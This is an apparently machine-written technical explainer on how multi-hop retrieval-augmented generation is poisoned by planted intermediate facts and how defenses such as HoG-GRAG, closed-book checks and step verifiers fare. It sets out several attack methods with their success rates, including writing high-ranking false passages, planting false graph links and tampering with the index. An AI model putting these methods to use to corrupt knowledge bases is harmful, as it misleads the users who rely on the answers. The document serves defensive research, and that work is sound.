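# Defending multi-hop retrieval against planted intermediate facts

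## How one false intermediate fact produces a wrong answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection, and not its training alone. A component called the retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then gives the model the few passages nearest to the question, often five or ten, and the model writes an answer from them. Organizations use RAG to give a model recent or private information without retraining it, but anyone who can add text to the collection also has a chance of getting that text in front of the model.

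A multi-hop question needs two or more facts found in sequence, each used to search for the next. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Greyhound buses depart in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, his band formed in Toronto, and the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A single search with the whole question returns passages about greyhound dogs and a person named Darling, because the question contains neither "Kevin Drew" nor "Toronto".

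Systems for such questions therefore work in a loop. The system writes a sub-question for one fact, retrieves passages, extracts the fact, and puts the person, place or thing it names into the next query. When it has enough facts, it writes the final answer. Each round is called a hop, the intermediate fact is a bridge fact, and the thing it names is the bridge entity. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) instructs its question-answering agent never to search for the full composed question, but to use the first search to identify the bridge entity, read the passage, and then search again with that entity.

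Researchers mostly test multi-hop retrieval systems on three sets of questions. HotpotQA (2018) has questions that connect different Wikipedia passages, and it marks the sentences that support each answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) combines Wikipedia text with the structured database Wikidata and records the inference path behind each answer. MuSiQue (2022) builds multi-hop questions by combining single-hop ones. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, warn that language models may have seen parts of such Wikipedia-based datasets in training, so results on them may not carry over to private collections. This probably makes defenses look stronger than they would be on a company's own files, because a model that remembers the true bridge fact can more easily resist a false one.

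### The Halden Optics example

In an invented example, a user asks, "Which river runs through the birthplace of the founder of Halden Optics?" The founder is Mira Toll, who was born in Arnsby, and the river there is the Lode. An attacker adds one passage to the collection, a plausible company history that falsely identifies Karl Vey as the founder. The collection already holds a genuine biography of Vey. If the system takes Vey as its first bridge entity, it can retrieve that biography, find his birthplace, and answer with the river there instead of the Lode.

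| Hop | Sub-question | Without the attack | With the attack | Status of the attacked fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who founded Halden Optics? | Mira Toll | Karl Vey | False, from the planted passage |
| 2 | What is the founder's birthplace? | Arnsby | Brackwell | True of Vey |
| 3 | Which river runs through that town? | The Lode | The Senn | True of Brackwell |

Only one of the three facts in the attacked run is false. The attacker wrote nothing about towns or rivers, and genuine passages supplied the other two facts. A reader checking the record finds a company, a founder, his birthplace and its river, each supported by a passage, and no step contradicts another.

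Genuine documents contradict the attack only at hop 1, where the planted passage competes with any genuine text that links Halden Optics to Toll. By hop 2 the query is about Vey, and genuine sources all confirm that he comes from Brackwell, so retrieving more evidence makes the wrong answer look better supported. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, describe the same mechanism in a different attack, in which the first wrong entity becomes the next search query, later searches collect evidence about it, and the trace looks coherent after the initial mistake.

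### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the Halden case can only add passages to the collection, and cannot alter the model, the retriever, the user's question or the genuine passages. This kind of access is not unusual. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, lists edits to a wiki page, uploads to a shared repository and the compromise of an upstream data source. This attacker could edit a page to insert a false sentence but not to delete the true one, which matters because most defenses rely on the true passage still being in the collection.

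Some published attacks assume an attacker with more power than this, or a different kind of power. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) concerns a malicious retriever, which inspecting the documents would not reveal. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker rearrange and re-emphasize genuine documents without inserting any false claim, so a defense that looks for false facts has none to find. Other attackers use prompt injection, which means planting commands for the model instead of false evidence.

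*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic idea of poisoning a collection with false evidence. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then writes texts that the retriever will rank highly for that question and that will lead the model to give the wrong answer. An attacker with no access to the retriever can get a high ranking by pasting the question in front of the false paragraph. With five texts planted per question in collections of millions, PaLM 2's answer contained the attacker's chosen answer for 97 percent of target questions from Natural Questions (mostly single-fact questions) and 99 percent from HotpotQA.

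The HotpotQA figure is weak evidence about hops, though, because the system searched only once and the planted texts filled essentially all five of the passages it retrieved, leaving the model no genuine evidence to weigh. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later measured 81 percent for the same attack on HotpotQA, again counting the attacker's chosen answer as success. When they added more genuine passages containing the right answer, the rate fell to 20 percent, and when they added still more, it fell to 5 percent. Korn planted a single document, worded to discredit older sources, among the ten retrieved. On single-hop questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack, a plain one-search system gave the attacker's answer 81.9 percent of the time, while a design in which the model inspects a large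 body of text by program gave it 24.4 percent of the time.

Both results bear on which fact in a chain an attacker would falsify. The attacker can choose one that few pages mention and leave the others alone. For example, the founder of a small lens maker may appear on one page, while hundreds may cover the river in a well-known town.

Few studies have directly measured the Halden pattern, in which a planted passage works only together with genuine evidence, and so far they show little success for the attacker. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, built 311 such cases from HotpotQA. With a small open model, Llama-3-8B, the attacker's target appeared in 27 answers, compared with 10 when nothing had been planted. Only 7 of the 27 met the strict criterion of needing both the planted and the genuine passages; in 17, the planted passage alone was enough. With a 70-billion-parameter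 model, no case met the strict criterion. But Dahal and Xiong retrieved passages only once per question. In the Halden case, a single search might well miss Vey's biography, whereas a system that searches hop by hop would search for it specifically. The low numbers are encouraging for systems that search once, but they don't show how often the pattern succeeds against hop-by-hop systems, which are the most exposed to it.

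### Where the false fact enters in different designs

A system with fixed decomposition writes all its sub-questions before it searches: the founder of Halden Optics, the birthplace of [answer 1], the river through [answer 2]. It then fills the blanks in order, and once "Karl Vey" fills the first blank, no later step revisits it. Such plans also fail without an attacker. Kang and Li describe a run of LogicRAG, a system that plans ahead, on a question about the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme. The plan included a search for the composer's record label instead of the guitarist's, and the system returned the owner of the wrong label.

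An iterative agent chooses each query after reading the previous results. Zhou and colleagues describe this cycle as a thought (the model's current working notes), an action (usually a search) and an observation (the passages returned), repeated until the agent answers. An agent can search twice for the founder, reword the query or open a full document. Korn points out that these extra steps can act as an informal majority vote across sources. But the agent can also go straight to searching for Vey's birthplace, because the basic loop doesn't require a second check.

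An agent's ability to search again weakens crude attacks. On all three multi-hop datasets tested in *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), PoisonedRAG-style texts produced the attacker's answer in at most 10 percent of agent runs, while passages that redirected the search step by step did so in 23 to 78 percent.

In retrieval over a knowledge graph, the false fact enters before anyone asks a question, when a language model reads the collection and extracts triples. These are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Halden Optics, founded by, Mira Toll). The triples form the graph, and the system answers a question by following links from the entities in it. The planted passage adds the triple (Halden Optics, founded by, Karl Vey). The graph already contains genuine links from Vey to Brackwell and from Brackwell to the Senn, so the one false link completes a path to the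 wrong river.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that GraphRAG, a graph-based system, is more vulnerable to planted links than to planted answers. They count an attack as successful when the system gives a wrong answer or, in their targeted setting, the attacker's chosen one. On MuSiQue, texts that asserted a false final answer succeeded 88.4 percent of the time against plain RAG and 57.6 percent against GraphRAG. Liang and colleagues attribute GraphRAG's resistance to the extracting model, which tends to drop a false statement when it reads the true one beside it, and to retrieval that favors entities with many links, which a newly invented entity lacks. An attack that planted a false relation, together with supporting ones, succeeded up to 98 percent of the time across their datasets. One such relation also affects every question that depends on it. The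 false founder of Halden Optics would misdirect a question about the founder's university as well as the one about the river.

The ranking of the two attacks does not hold everywhere. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on a system for construction regulations, an attack on the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 targets and an attack on the text succeeded on 33, with the same budget of planted material. A defender with a graph-based system should test against both attacks.

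All of these designs also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, Kang and Li found that plain RAG retrieved the full chain of evidence 7 percent of the time, most graph-based methods 6 to 10 percent, and iterative methods 19 to 41 percent. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a defense has to distinguish planted facts from ordinary failures.

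### How the risk grows with the number of hops

Suppose that an attacker has a chance p of corrupting each hop. A hop stays sound with probability 1 − p, and if the hops are independent, all k of them stay sound with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.3 and k = 3 this gives 1 − 0.343, or about 66 percent, more than twice the risk at a single hop. Zhou and colleagues, who state the formula, use 0.3 as an illustration, not a measured rate. By the same formula, a defense that aims to keep the corruption of three-hop chains below 10 percent must keep the risk at each hop below about 3.4 percent.

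Independence is a strong assumption. The same model reads every hop and the same attacker may have written all the planted passages, so a system that accepts one may be likely to accept the next. If all we know is that each of three hops has a 30 percent risk of corruption, the risk for the chain could be anywhere from 30 percent, if the failures always coincide, to 90 percent, if they never do. The calculation doesn't need independence if p at each hop is defined as the chance of corruption given that all earlier hops were sound. Multiplying (1 − p) across the hops, using each hop's own value, then gives the exact chance that the whole chain is sound. Measuring p at hop 2 therefore requires counting only the runs that got hop 1 right.

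The formula also assumes that the attacker targets every hop. With one planted passage about the founder, as in the Halden case, the risk at hops 2 and 3 is zero, so the risk for the chain equals the risk at hop 1. An attacker with several passages benefits from longer chains because each extra hop is another chance for planted text to be retrieved.

A corrupted chain does not always end in a wrong answer, because an agent may notice the error and correct it. Astaraki and colleagues observed iterative systems correcting early wrong hypotheses on chemistry questions with no attacker present. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) examined agents under attack that first adopted poisoned evidence about fake brands and later obtained strict verification. With a defense in place, 81.8 percent of these runs recovered from the simplest poisoning and 66.7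 percent from the more sophisticated kinds. These rates exclude runs in which the agent never obtained strict verification, so the recovery rate over all misled runs could be much lower.

*NoteVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images, examined runs in which search turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent had often adopted a wrong hypothesis early and used its later searches to reinforce it. Those runs averaged 7.11 searches, compared with 6.91 in the runs where search helped, so searching more did not in itself protect the agent.

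### Where a defender can act

The earliest chance to catch a false bridge fact is before the system accepts it. At hop 1 of the Halden question, the system may have retrieved both the passages about Toll and those about Vey. A check there can compare "Karl Vey" with what the model learned in training or require a second, independent source. The contradiction is never as direct at a later point. The drawback is that the check has to run at every hop of every question, even though nearly all questions will be free of attack.

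Between hops, the system can check whether the new evidence connects to the earlier evidence. If a biography of Karl Vey covers his whole career but never mentions Halden Optics, the system has reason to search again before going on to Brackwell.

Before giving a final answer, the system can compare several reasoning paths, each a complete sequence of bridge facts from question to answer. If one path ends at the Lode and another at the Senn, the system has reason to investigate or decline to answer. Checking only that the cited passages support the last step does little to catch the error, because the Senn really does run through Brackwell.

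The remaining chance to catch the planted passage comes after a user reports that the river is wrong. Searching the collection for "Senn" finds only genuine passages, because the planted one doesn't mention a river. To trace the error, the investigator needs a log of each sub-question, the passages retrieved for it and the fact the system took from them. Removing the planted passage then also corrects the answer to every other question that depends on who founded Halden Optics.

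## Checking that the hops fit together

A defense can look for breaks in a chain of facts without knowing whether any single fact is true. Two kinds are easy to detect, when a sub-question has no answer in the retrieved evidence and when it has several. In *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026) used these two signs to build Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG (HoG-GRAG), a defense for graph-based systems. It runs after retrieval and before the model writes its answer, so an operator can add it without retraining the model or rebuilding the graph.

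### The procedure

A graph-based system answers each question using a small part of its graph, called the retrieved subgraph. In the experiments, retrieval selected the top five entities and top five relationships. HoG-GRAG checks that subgraph as follows.

1. It splits the question into ordered sub-questions, leaving a blank in each later one for the previous answer.
2. It asks a language model to list every answer to the first sub-question that the subgraph supports.
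3. If the list has exactly one entry, it puts that entry into the next sub-question and repeats step 2.
4. If the list is empty (hop failure) or has more than one entry (hop ambiguity), it flags the question and records the hop.

A question whose every hop yields exactly one candidate passes, and the system answers it as usual.

The wording of step 2 matters. Noughabi and colleagues instruct the model to use only the supplied context, to include a candidate even if other sentences contradict or negate it, and not to prefer the more prominent candidate. This counters the attack by Liang and colleagues, which presents the false fact as an update to the true one. In their example, a planted text says that after a certain date the malware Stuxnet stopped using one technique and switched to another, and gives a reason for the change. Removing the date lowered the attack's average success rate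 by 18.3 points, removing the reason lowered it by 11.6, and removing the explicit denial of the old fact lowered it by 7.0. A model asked for the single best answer tends to accept such an update, but a model asked for all candidates should still list the older fact.

Once HoG-GRAG has flagged a question, it tries to repair the chain. At a hop with no candidate, it first searches the full graph, because retrieval may have missed the fact. If the full graph has no answer either, it tries candidates it set aside at earlier ambiguous hops. If none remain, it backtracks to the previous hop and looks for a different answer there. When the chain is complete, it rebuilds the subgraph by removing the entities and relationships it classifies as compromised and adding the few missing facts the chain needs. The model then answers from the rebuilt subgraph.

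An ambiguous last hop needs a separate rule, since no later hop exists to expose a bad choice. HoG-GRAG gives each candidate c the score

score(c) = |Φ(c) ∩ E|,

where Φ(c) is the set of evidence items that support c, and E is the set of items already used at earlier hops. The candidate that shares the most evidence with the rest of the chain wins, and the procedure breaks ties arbitrarily.

### The procedure on the Halden question

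Suppose the subgraph contains both founder links, the genuine one to Mira Toll and the planted one to Karl Vey. At hop 1 the model lists both names, and HoG-GRAG flags the question as ambiguous. This is a good result for a check with no outside knowledge, because it finds the hop where the false fact entered, although it can't determine which founder is real.

The repair may still go wrong. If it tries Toll first, it finds Arnsby and then the Lode. If it tries Vey first, it finds Brackwell and then the Senn, and since neither hop fails, it does not go back to Toll. Even if Vey's birthplace is missing from the subgraph, the repair looks him up in the full graph before going back a hop. The full graph contains his genuine birthplace, so this step, which is designed to recover missing evidence, completes the false chain.

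If the attacker had instead named an invented founder who appears nowhere else in the collection, hop 2 would have no answer in the subgraph or the full graph, and the repair would turn to Toll.

| Founder links in the subgraph | Planted founder's birthplace | Flag | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | In the graph | Ambiguity at hop 1 | Depends on which founder it tries first |
| Both | Nowhere | Ambiguity at hop 1 | Settles on Toll |
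| Planted one only | In the graph | None | None, and the answer is the Senn |
| Planted one only | Nowhere | Failure at hop 2 | Goes back to hop 1 for another founder |

In the third row, the attack succeeds undetected. The full graph may contain the true founder, but the detection step reads only what retrieval selected for the whole question. Running a separate retrieval for each sub-question would probably turn some of these cases into the first row.

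### What the tests found

Noughabi and colleagues tested two systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG and the open-source LightRAG, which combines a graph with ordinary text search, on questions from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. They used only questions that people had already split into steps in the BREAK dataset, and kept only those that the system answered correctly before any attack. From these they drew 300 questions per dataset.

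For each attacked question, they planted one text that denied the true fact, asserted a false one and gave a reason, along with three texts that linked the false entity to other real entities. They then rebuilt the graph and, for each dataset and system, kept 300 questions that the system now answered wrongly, so an undefended system scores zero on this set.

HoG-GRAG flagged between 70.67 and 82.67 percent of the attacked questions, depending on the dataset and system. It also flagged 6.33 to 9.33 percent of the clean questions, but the system still answered 97.67 to 99 percent of the clean questions correctly. The defense needed 3.12 to 3.97 extra model calls per question on average. The decompositions were supplied, so a system that has to write its own would probably need at least one more call.

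Simpler defenses barely helped on the same attacked questions. Rewording the question before retrieval, or letting the model use its own knowledge, still left the attack successful on 90.33 to 100 percent of them. Liang and colleagues had earlier tried a different consistency check against their own attack. They generated three answers from the same retrieved context, with some randomness, and had a model compare the reasoning behind them. This stopped roughly 10 percent of attacks on geographical and medical questions and was ineffective on cybersecurity ones, probably because all three answers came from the same poisoned context and so their reasoning usually agreed. HoG-GRAG prompts the model for other answers the context supports, which can expose a conflict even when the model would choose the false fact every time.

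### How much the repair recovers

The paper reports that the repair recovered 61.32 to 84.52 percent of questions. These percentages appear to be shares of the flagged questions, not of all attacked questions. The lowest, 61.32 percent, matches 130 of the 212 questions flagged in that test, whereas 61.32 percent of all 300 attacked questions would be 183.96, which is not a whole number. The other three percentages also correspond to whole numbers of questions only when taken as shares of the flagged questions. The last column below is calculated from the paper's tables and does not appear in the paper.

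| Flagged, of 300 attacked | Answer recovered | Share of flagged | Share of all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 | 180 | 72.58% | 60.0% |
| 239 | 202 | 84.52% | 67.3% |
| 232 | 162 | 69.83% | 54.0% |
| 212 | 130 | 61.32% | 43.3% |

Over the four tests, the defense restored the correct answer to 674 of 1,200 attacked questions, or 56 percent. It failed to flag 269 of the others, and it flagged the remaining 257 but failed to correct them. Because the failures are split almost evenly between detection and repair, perfecting only one would still leave about a fifth of the attacks successful.

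Restoring more than half of the answers after every attack had succeeded is a substantial improvement on the simpler defenses. But some features of the test probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The planted text explicitly denied the true fact, so it often had to name the true entity. An attacker who only asserted the false fact might draw less attention to the true one but be less persuasive.

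The graphs were also sparse, with 9,708 to 15,360 entities and only 0.52 to 0.64 relationships per entity. In such a graph, a wrong bridge entity will often lack the kind of link that the next hop needs, so the chain breaks where the check can detect it. A company's graph of its own people, products and suppliers could be much denser, and then more wrong entities would have the needed link, as Vey does.

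### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Half of the questions in these tests were attacked, but the share would be far smaller in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions carry an attack that would succeed. At the middle of the reported ranges, HoG-GRAG would flag 78 percent of the attacked questions and 8 percent of the clean ones. That makes 78 true flags and 792 false ones, so only 9 percent of the flags would be correct. That share would be 12 percent at the best reported rates and 7 percent at the worst. For half of the flags to be correct at this attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent.

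Even these figures may be optimistic, because the clean test set included only questions the system could already answer. Questions with missing evidence would produce many more hop failures, and most systems normally miss some evidence, as the retrieval results on three-hop MuSiQue questions showed. The check can also raise false alarms when a hop has several true answers. If Halden Optics had two founders, the check would flag every question about "the founder" even without an attack.

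Each flag should therefore start the automatic repair rather than a manual investigation, because a false flag then does little harm. In each clean set, HoG-GRAG flagged 19 to 28 questions and the system ended up with 3 to 7 wrong answers, so the repair usually returned to the correct answer. Flags are more useful to a person in bulk. If the log shows many ambiguities about the same company at the same hop, someone should check what the collection contains about that company.

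The small loss of clean accuracy can outweigh the repair's benefit when attacks are rare. In the same 10,000 questions, the repair would restore correct answers to between 43 and 67 attacked questions but lose correct answers to between 99 and 231 clean ones. By this count, the defense gains more correct answers than it loses only when attacks reach somewhere between 1.5 and 5 percent of questions. The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of lost answers per test, and an answer chosen by an attacker may do far more damage than an accidental error. Still, it suggests running the repair selectively, for example on questions that draw on pages anyone can edit.

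### Attacks that pass the check

One of the failures that Noughabi and colleagues report is an example of the Vey problem. The question was which stadium hosted the bowl game that Nevada won under coach Jeff Tisdel. The game was the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl, but the attack changed it to the Rose Bowl. The next hop was to find where the Rose Bowl was played, and the subgraph contained only one answer, Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium. That answer is wrong, but the check doesn't test whether answers are true. It raised no flag because it found only one candidate at each hop.

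Checking backward from Vey's biography for a mention of Halden Optics might catch such a case. HoG-GRAG's detection step runs only forward, so its results don't show how well a backward check would work. A short biography might omit a real company, and an attacker could plant a second document to confirm the first.

At the last hop, the check has only one of its two signs to go on, because there is no later hop that could fail. It also missed a planted answer to a question about which conference Ron Baxter's former basketball team plays in. The system correctly identified the University of Texas team but then found only the planted answer, the Mid-American Conference. If the subgraph had also contained the true answer, HoG-GRAG would have flagged an ambiguity, but its scoring rule might not have resolved it. On a question about when Old Trafford Cricket Ground opened, 1857 and 1860 scored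 equally, and the arbitrary tie-break chose 1860, the wrong date. When two final answers tie, abstaining or searching again would be safer than guessing.

An attacker can also supply the rest of the chain. Liang and colleagues tested a version of their attack that connects the false bridge entity directly to a chosen wrong answer. GraphRAG gave that answer to 89.2 percent of the MuSiQue questions and to between 73.8 and 95.0 percent in three specialist domains. HoG-GRAG was tested on supporting texts that made the false entity look well connected, but those texts did not have to answer the next sub-question. With a complete false chain, the later hops would not fail, so backtracking would never start. Hop 1 would still be ambiguous as long as the true founder was still in the subgraph.

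Supporting texts also threaten that condition. Liang and colleagues found that using three supporting relationships instead of none improved their attack by 40 to 60 percent, partly because the extra links raise the false entity in GraphRAG's ranking. When the subgraph has room for only five relationships, a well-supported false founder might push out the true one. A defender can retrieve more relationships per hop, which has little downside in a sparse graph but will probably produce more false ambiguities in a dense one.

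The check depends on how well the question is split into sub-questions. In these tests, people wrote the sub-questions beforehand, but a deployed system has to generate them. If it asks who runs Halden Optics instead of who founded it, the evidence may contain exactly one clear answer, and the check will approve a chain that answers a different question. The misdirected record-label search in Kang and Li's *Top Gun* case is an error of this kind. A bad sub-question that has no answer does less harm, because the check flags it.

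### Longer chains and missing facts

Noughabi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two-hop questions. Longer questions would give the check more chances to detect a false entity, but also more chances to flag a clean question. If hops trigger false flags independently and at the same rate, a four-hop question passes only when both of its two-hop halves pass, so the reported false-flag rates of 6.33 to 9.33 percent would rise to between 12 and 18 percent. The repair would also have more combinations of candidates to try. The attack does not seem to weaken with length, since Liang and colleagues reported a success rate of 87.8 percent on 130 three-hop questions.

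The other limit acknowledged in the paper is more serious. HoG-GRAG, like most defenses, assumes that the genuine facts survive the attack. This is reasonable if the attacker can only add documents, but doubtful if the attacker can reach the index, meaning the stored graph and the structures used to search it. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack that modifies index structures. On HippoRAG2, another graph-based system, the attack changed 49 of 311,419 structures and had a reported success rate of 94.44 percent on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. If such a change removed or hid the link to Toll, the check would find only Vey and pass him. An operator who relies on HoG-GRAG should therefore keep the index under stricter access control than the documents, and be able to rebuild it from them.

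Added documents can also obscure the genuine facts without deleting them. LightRAG stores a written description of each entity and relationship, and *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out that these descriptions carry no record of their source documents. When the paper's defense withheld the text of an unregistered document, wording from that document still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and planted text reached it the same way. A repair that deletes the link between Halden Optics and Vey might therefore leave a sentence about Vey in the company's description. Searching the rebuilt subgraph for the names of rejected candidates would be an easy precaution.

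The detection step does not strictly need a graph. An agent that searches ordinary text could list every founder named in the passages retrieved at hop 1 before choosing one. It might do better than HoG-GRAG at this step, because it searches separately for the founder and so is more likely to retrieve both names. This is a conjecture, as the published tests cover only the two graph-based systems.

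### Verifiers trained on honest errors

Fixed rules such as "exactly one candidate" are crude, and a trained model might judge the steps better. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a verifier that reads a question and the steps so far, writes a short rationale, and labels the latest step good or bad. Its training data came from 31,728 attempts at 2,000 multi-hop questions, with each step labeled by a larger model. They then used the verifier to pick out better and worse steps for training a question-answering model. Only the question-answering model runs when a user asks a question, so PRO-Step as published trains a more careful system but does not check that system's steps while it answers.

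Training with the verifier improved the model's reasoning. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model without the verifier, 40.3 percent of its correct answers on a sample of three multi-hop datasets rested on at least one flawed intermediate step. With the verifier, the share fell to 26.8 percent. Across five datasets, the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 32.7 to 34.5 percent.

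Kim and colleagues also tried the verifier as a judge of finished attempts, which is closer to what a defender would want. They generated 128 attempts at each question and weighted each attempt's vote by its lowest step score. On HotpotQA, the weighted vote reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for an unweighted vote. Two existing verifiers, one for mathematics and one for general reasoning, often did worse than the unweighted vote when used to pick the single best attempt, and they got worse as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers giving high scores to plausible attempts that the documents did not support.

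Requiring the verifier to find support in the documents solves that problem but protects little against a planted passage. The labeling instructions for PRO-Step tell the labeling model not to use its own knowledge and to treat any claim missing from the retrieved documents as invented. "Karl Vey founded Halden Optics" appears in a retrieved document, is specific, and helps answer the question, so it would probably earn a good label. The labeling model was at least given the correct final answer, which the finished verifier doesn't have. Kim and colleagues did not test planted passages, so this is a prediction based on their instructions.

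The paper's own example shows that the verifier is suited to catching errors that conflict with the question. A question concerned Vernon Sewell, but a baseline system confused him with John Sewell and answered too early. The verifier rejected that step, and the system kept searching until it found the right man. The mismatch was visible because the question contained the correct name. The Halden question names no founder, so a verifier has nothing in it to compare with "Karl Vey".

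The labels are also less reliable at the steps an attacker would target. Kim and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 steps. The two models agreed closely on final answers, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.52 on search steps, where a system commits to a bridge entity, and only 0.12 on pure reasoning steps.

*KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) trains a model to backtrack by inserting errors into correct reasoning chains over a knowledge graph and adding the corrections. When the model decides that an entity is wrong or cannot support further reasoning, it returns to the previous entity and picks another branch, going further back if necessary. This is more flexible than HoG-GRAG's fixed sequence, but it has the same weakness if the model relies mainly on dead ends to detect errors, because Vey supports further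 reasoning. The training method might be adapted to defend against such attacks by inserting false entities that have genuine facts at the next hop, with the true entity available in the same evidence. The model would then have to learn to react to the conflict at the first hop, since the later hops would not reveal the error.

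## Testing each bridge fact against what the model already knows

A consistency check can show that a collection names two founders for Halden Optics, but choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the retrieved text. The most readily available source is the language model's training. A model that learned who founded the company can detect a false founder even when retrieval returns only the planted passage, the case HoG-GRAG could not flag.

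The basic procedure, closed-book checking, adds a few steps to each hop.

1. Retrieve passages for the sub-question and extract the bridge fact, as usual.
2. In a separate call that contains no passages, ask the model the same sub-question. Allow "I don't know" as an answer.
3. Compare the two answers, treating different names for the same thing as a match.
4. If they match, accept the retrieved fact. If they don't, reject it or escalate, which means searching again, requiring another source or abstaining.

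The separate call matters because models tend to follow whatever coherent text is in their context. *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 676 HotpotQA questions with only false evidence in the context. When the false passages formed a complete chain from question to answer, GPT-4 gave the false answer 86.5 percent of the time. When key sentences were removed from the chain, it did so 52.2 percent of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but later results in this section show that the tendency persists. It probably also explains why Noughabi and colleagues found that letting the generator use its own knowledge barely helped, since the generator was reading the planted text at the same time.

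Checking each hop has an advantage over asking the model the whole question, because a model can know single facts without being able to combine them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-8B without retrieval in *ReliableRAG*. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 18.9 percent of questions in HotpotQA, 16.1 percent in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 percent in MuSiQue. A closed-book check on the final answer would therefore have almost no reliable answers to compare against on MuSiQue. A disagreement at one hop also shows where the false fact entered.

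But the model has to know the particular fact that the attacker changed. In the Halden case, knowing that Karl Vey came from Brackwell would only confirm the second step of the false chain.

### Why rejecting every disagreement is too harsh

Suppose the system rejects any bridge fact that the model can't confirm from memory, and the model can confirm a fraction κ of true bridge facts. On clean data, where every retrieved fact is true, a chain of n hops passes with probability κⁿ if the hops are independent. For κ = 0.6, the system would reject 64 percent of correct two-hop chains and about 78 percent of correct three-hop chains.

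A better model does not easily solve this, because it would have to know 97.5 percent of the bridge facts to pass 95 percent of clean two-hop chains. People use retrieval mainly for facts the model doesn't know.

The rule wrongly treats an answer of "I don't know" as evidence against the retrieved fact. That answer should leave the fact unconfirmed. Only a contradiction should count against it, and how much it counts should depend on the model's confidence.

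### A rule that uses the model's confidence

Let c be the share of hops at which the model gives a confident answer, and e the share of those confident answers that are wrong. If the system rejects a retrieved fact only when it contradicts a confident answer, it wrongly rejects a clean hop with probability c × e, and a clean chain of n hops passes with probability (1 − ce)ⁿ. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.05, about 95 percent of clean two-hop chains and 93 percent of clean three-hop chains pass. The same rule catches roughly half of the planted facts if the attacker chooses hops regardless of what the model knows.

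Even when most clean chains pass, most rejections can be mistaken if attacks are rare, as with HoG-GRAG's flags. Let π be the chance, before the check, that the retrieved fact is false. When the fact is true, a confident model disagrees only if it is wrong, which happens with probability e. When the fact is false, a confident model almost always disagrees, because agreeing would take the same error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the retrieved fact is false after a confident disagreement is about

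π / (π + (1 − π)e).

If 1 percent of retrieved facts are false (π) and 5 percent of the model's confident answers are wrong (e), 17 percent of rejections are correct. In the other five out of six, the document is right and the model is wrong. If accidental errors in retrieval and reading raise π to 10 percent, 69 percent of rejections are correct. A rejection is more likely right than wrong only when e is lower than about π.

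This gives a workable rule:

| Closed-book answer | What to do with the retrieved fact |
|---|---|
| Confident, same fact | Accept it |
| Unsure or "I don't know" | Treat it as unconfirmed and rely on other checks |
| Confident, different fact | Search again, and reject only if e is below π for this kind of question |

The operator has to measure e on sub-questions with known answers, preferably from their own collection, and separately for each level of confidence. π is harder to estimate, and if attackers avoid well-known facts, it will be lower than average at the hops where the model is confident. When in doubt, searching again is safer than rejecting, because it does much less harm when the model is wrong.

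The rule depends on a reliable confidence signal, and the available signals are weak. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested two of them in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, using a 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. One was the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer. It averaged −4.79 on questions the model could answer from memory and −3.67 on those it couldn't, so the model put more probability on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

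It worked better to ask the model the question five times and count how often its most common answer appeared. That answer made up 89 percent of the samples on questions the model knew and 67 percent on those it didn't, so a model can still easily seem sure of a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues used either signal to decide which attacked questions the model should answer from memory, accuracy was 21.8 or 21.9 percent, against 21.6 percent with neither. A perfect signal would have given 28.2 percent. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) similarly argues that the generation probabilities some filters rely on can reflect how confidently a model writes without capturing whether it knows the fact.

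Repeated sampling is therefore the better of the two signals, but an operator should test it on the model in use before using it to reject facts. A system can also avoid a strict accept-or-reject decision. BRIDGE, the method in *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025), adjusts how much weight it gives internal and retrieved knowledge for each question, then chooses a response strategy.

### ReliableRAG: a credibility score for every fact

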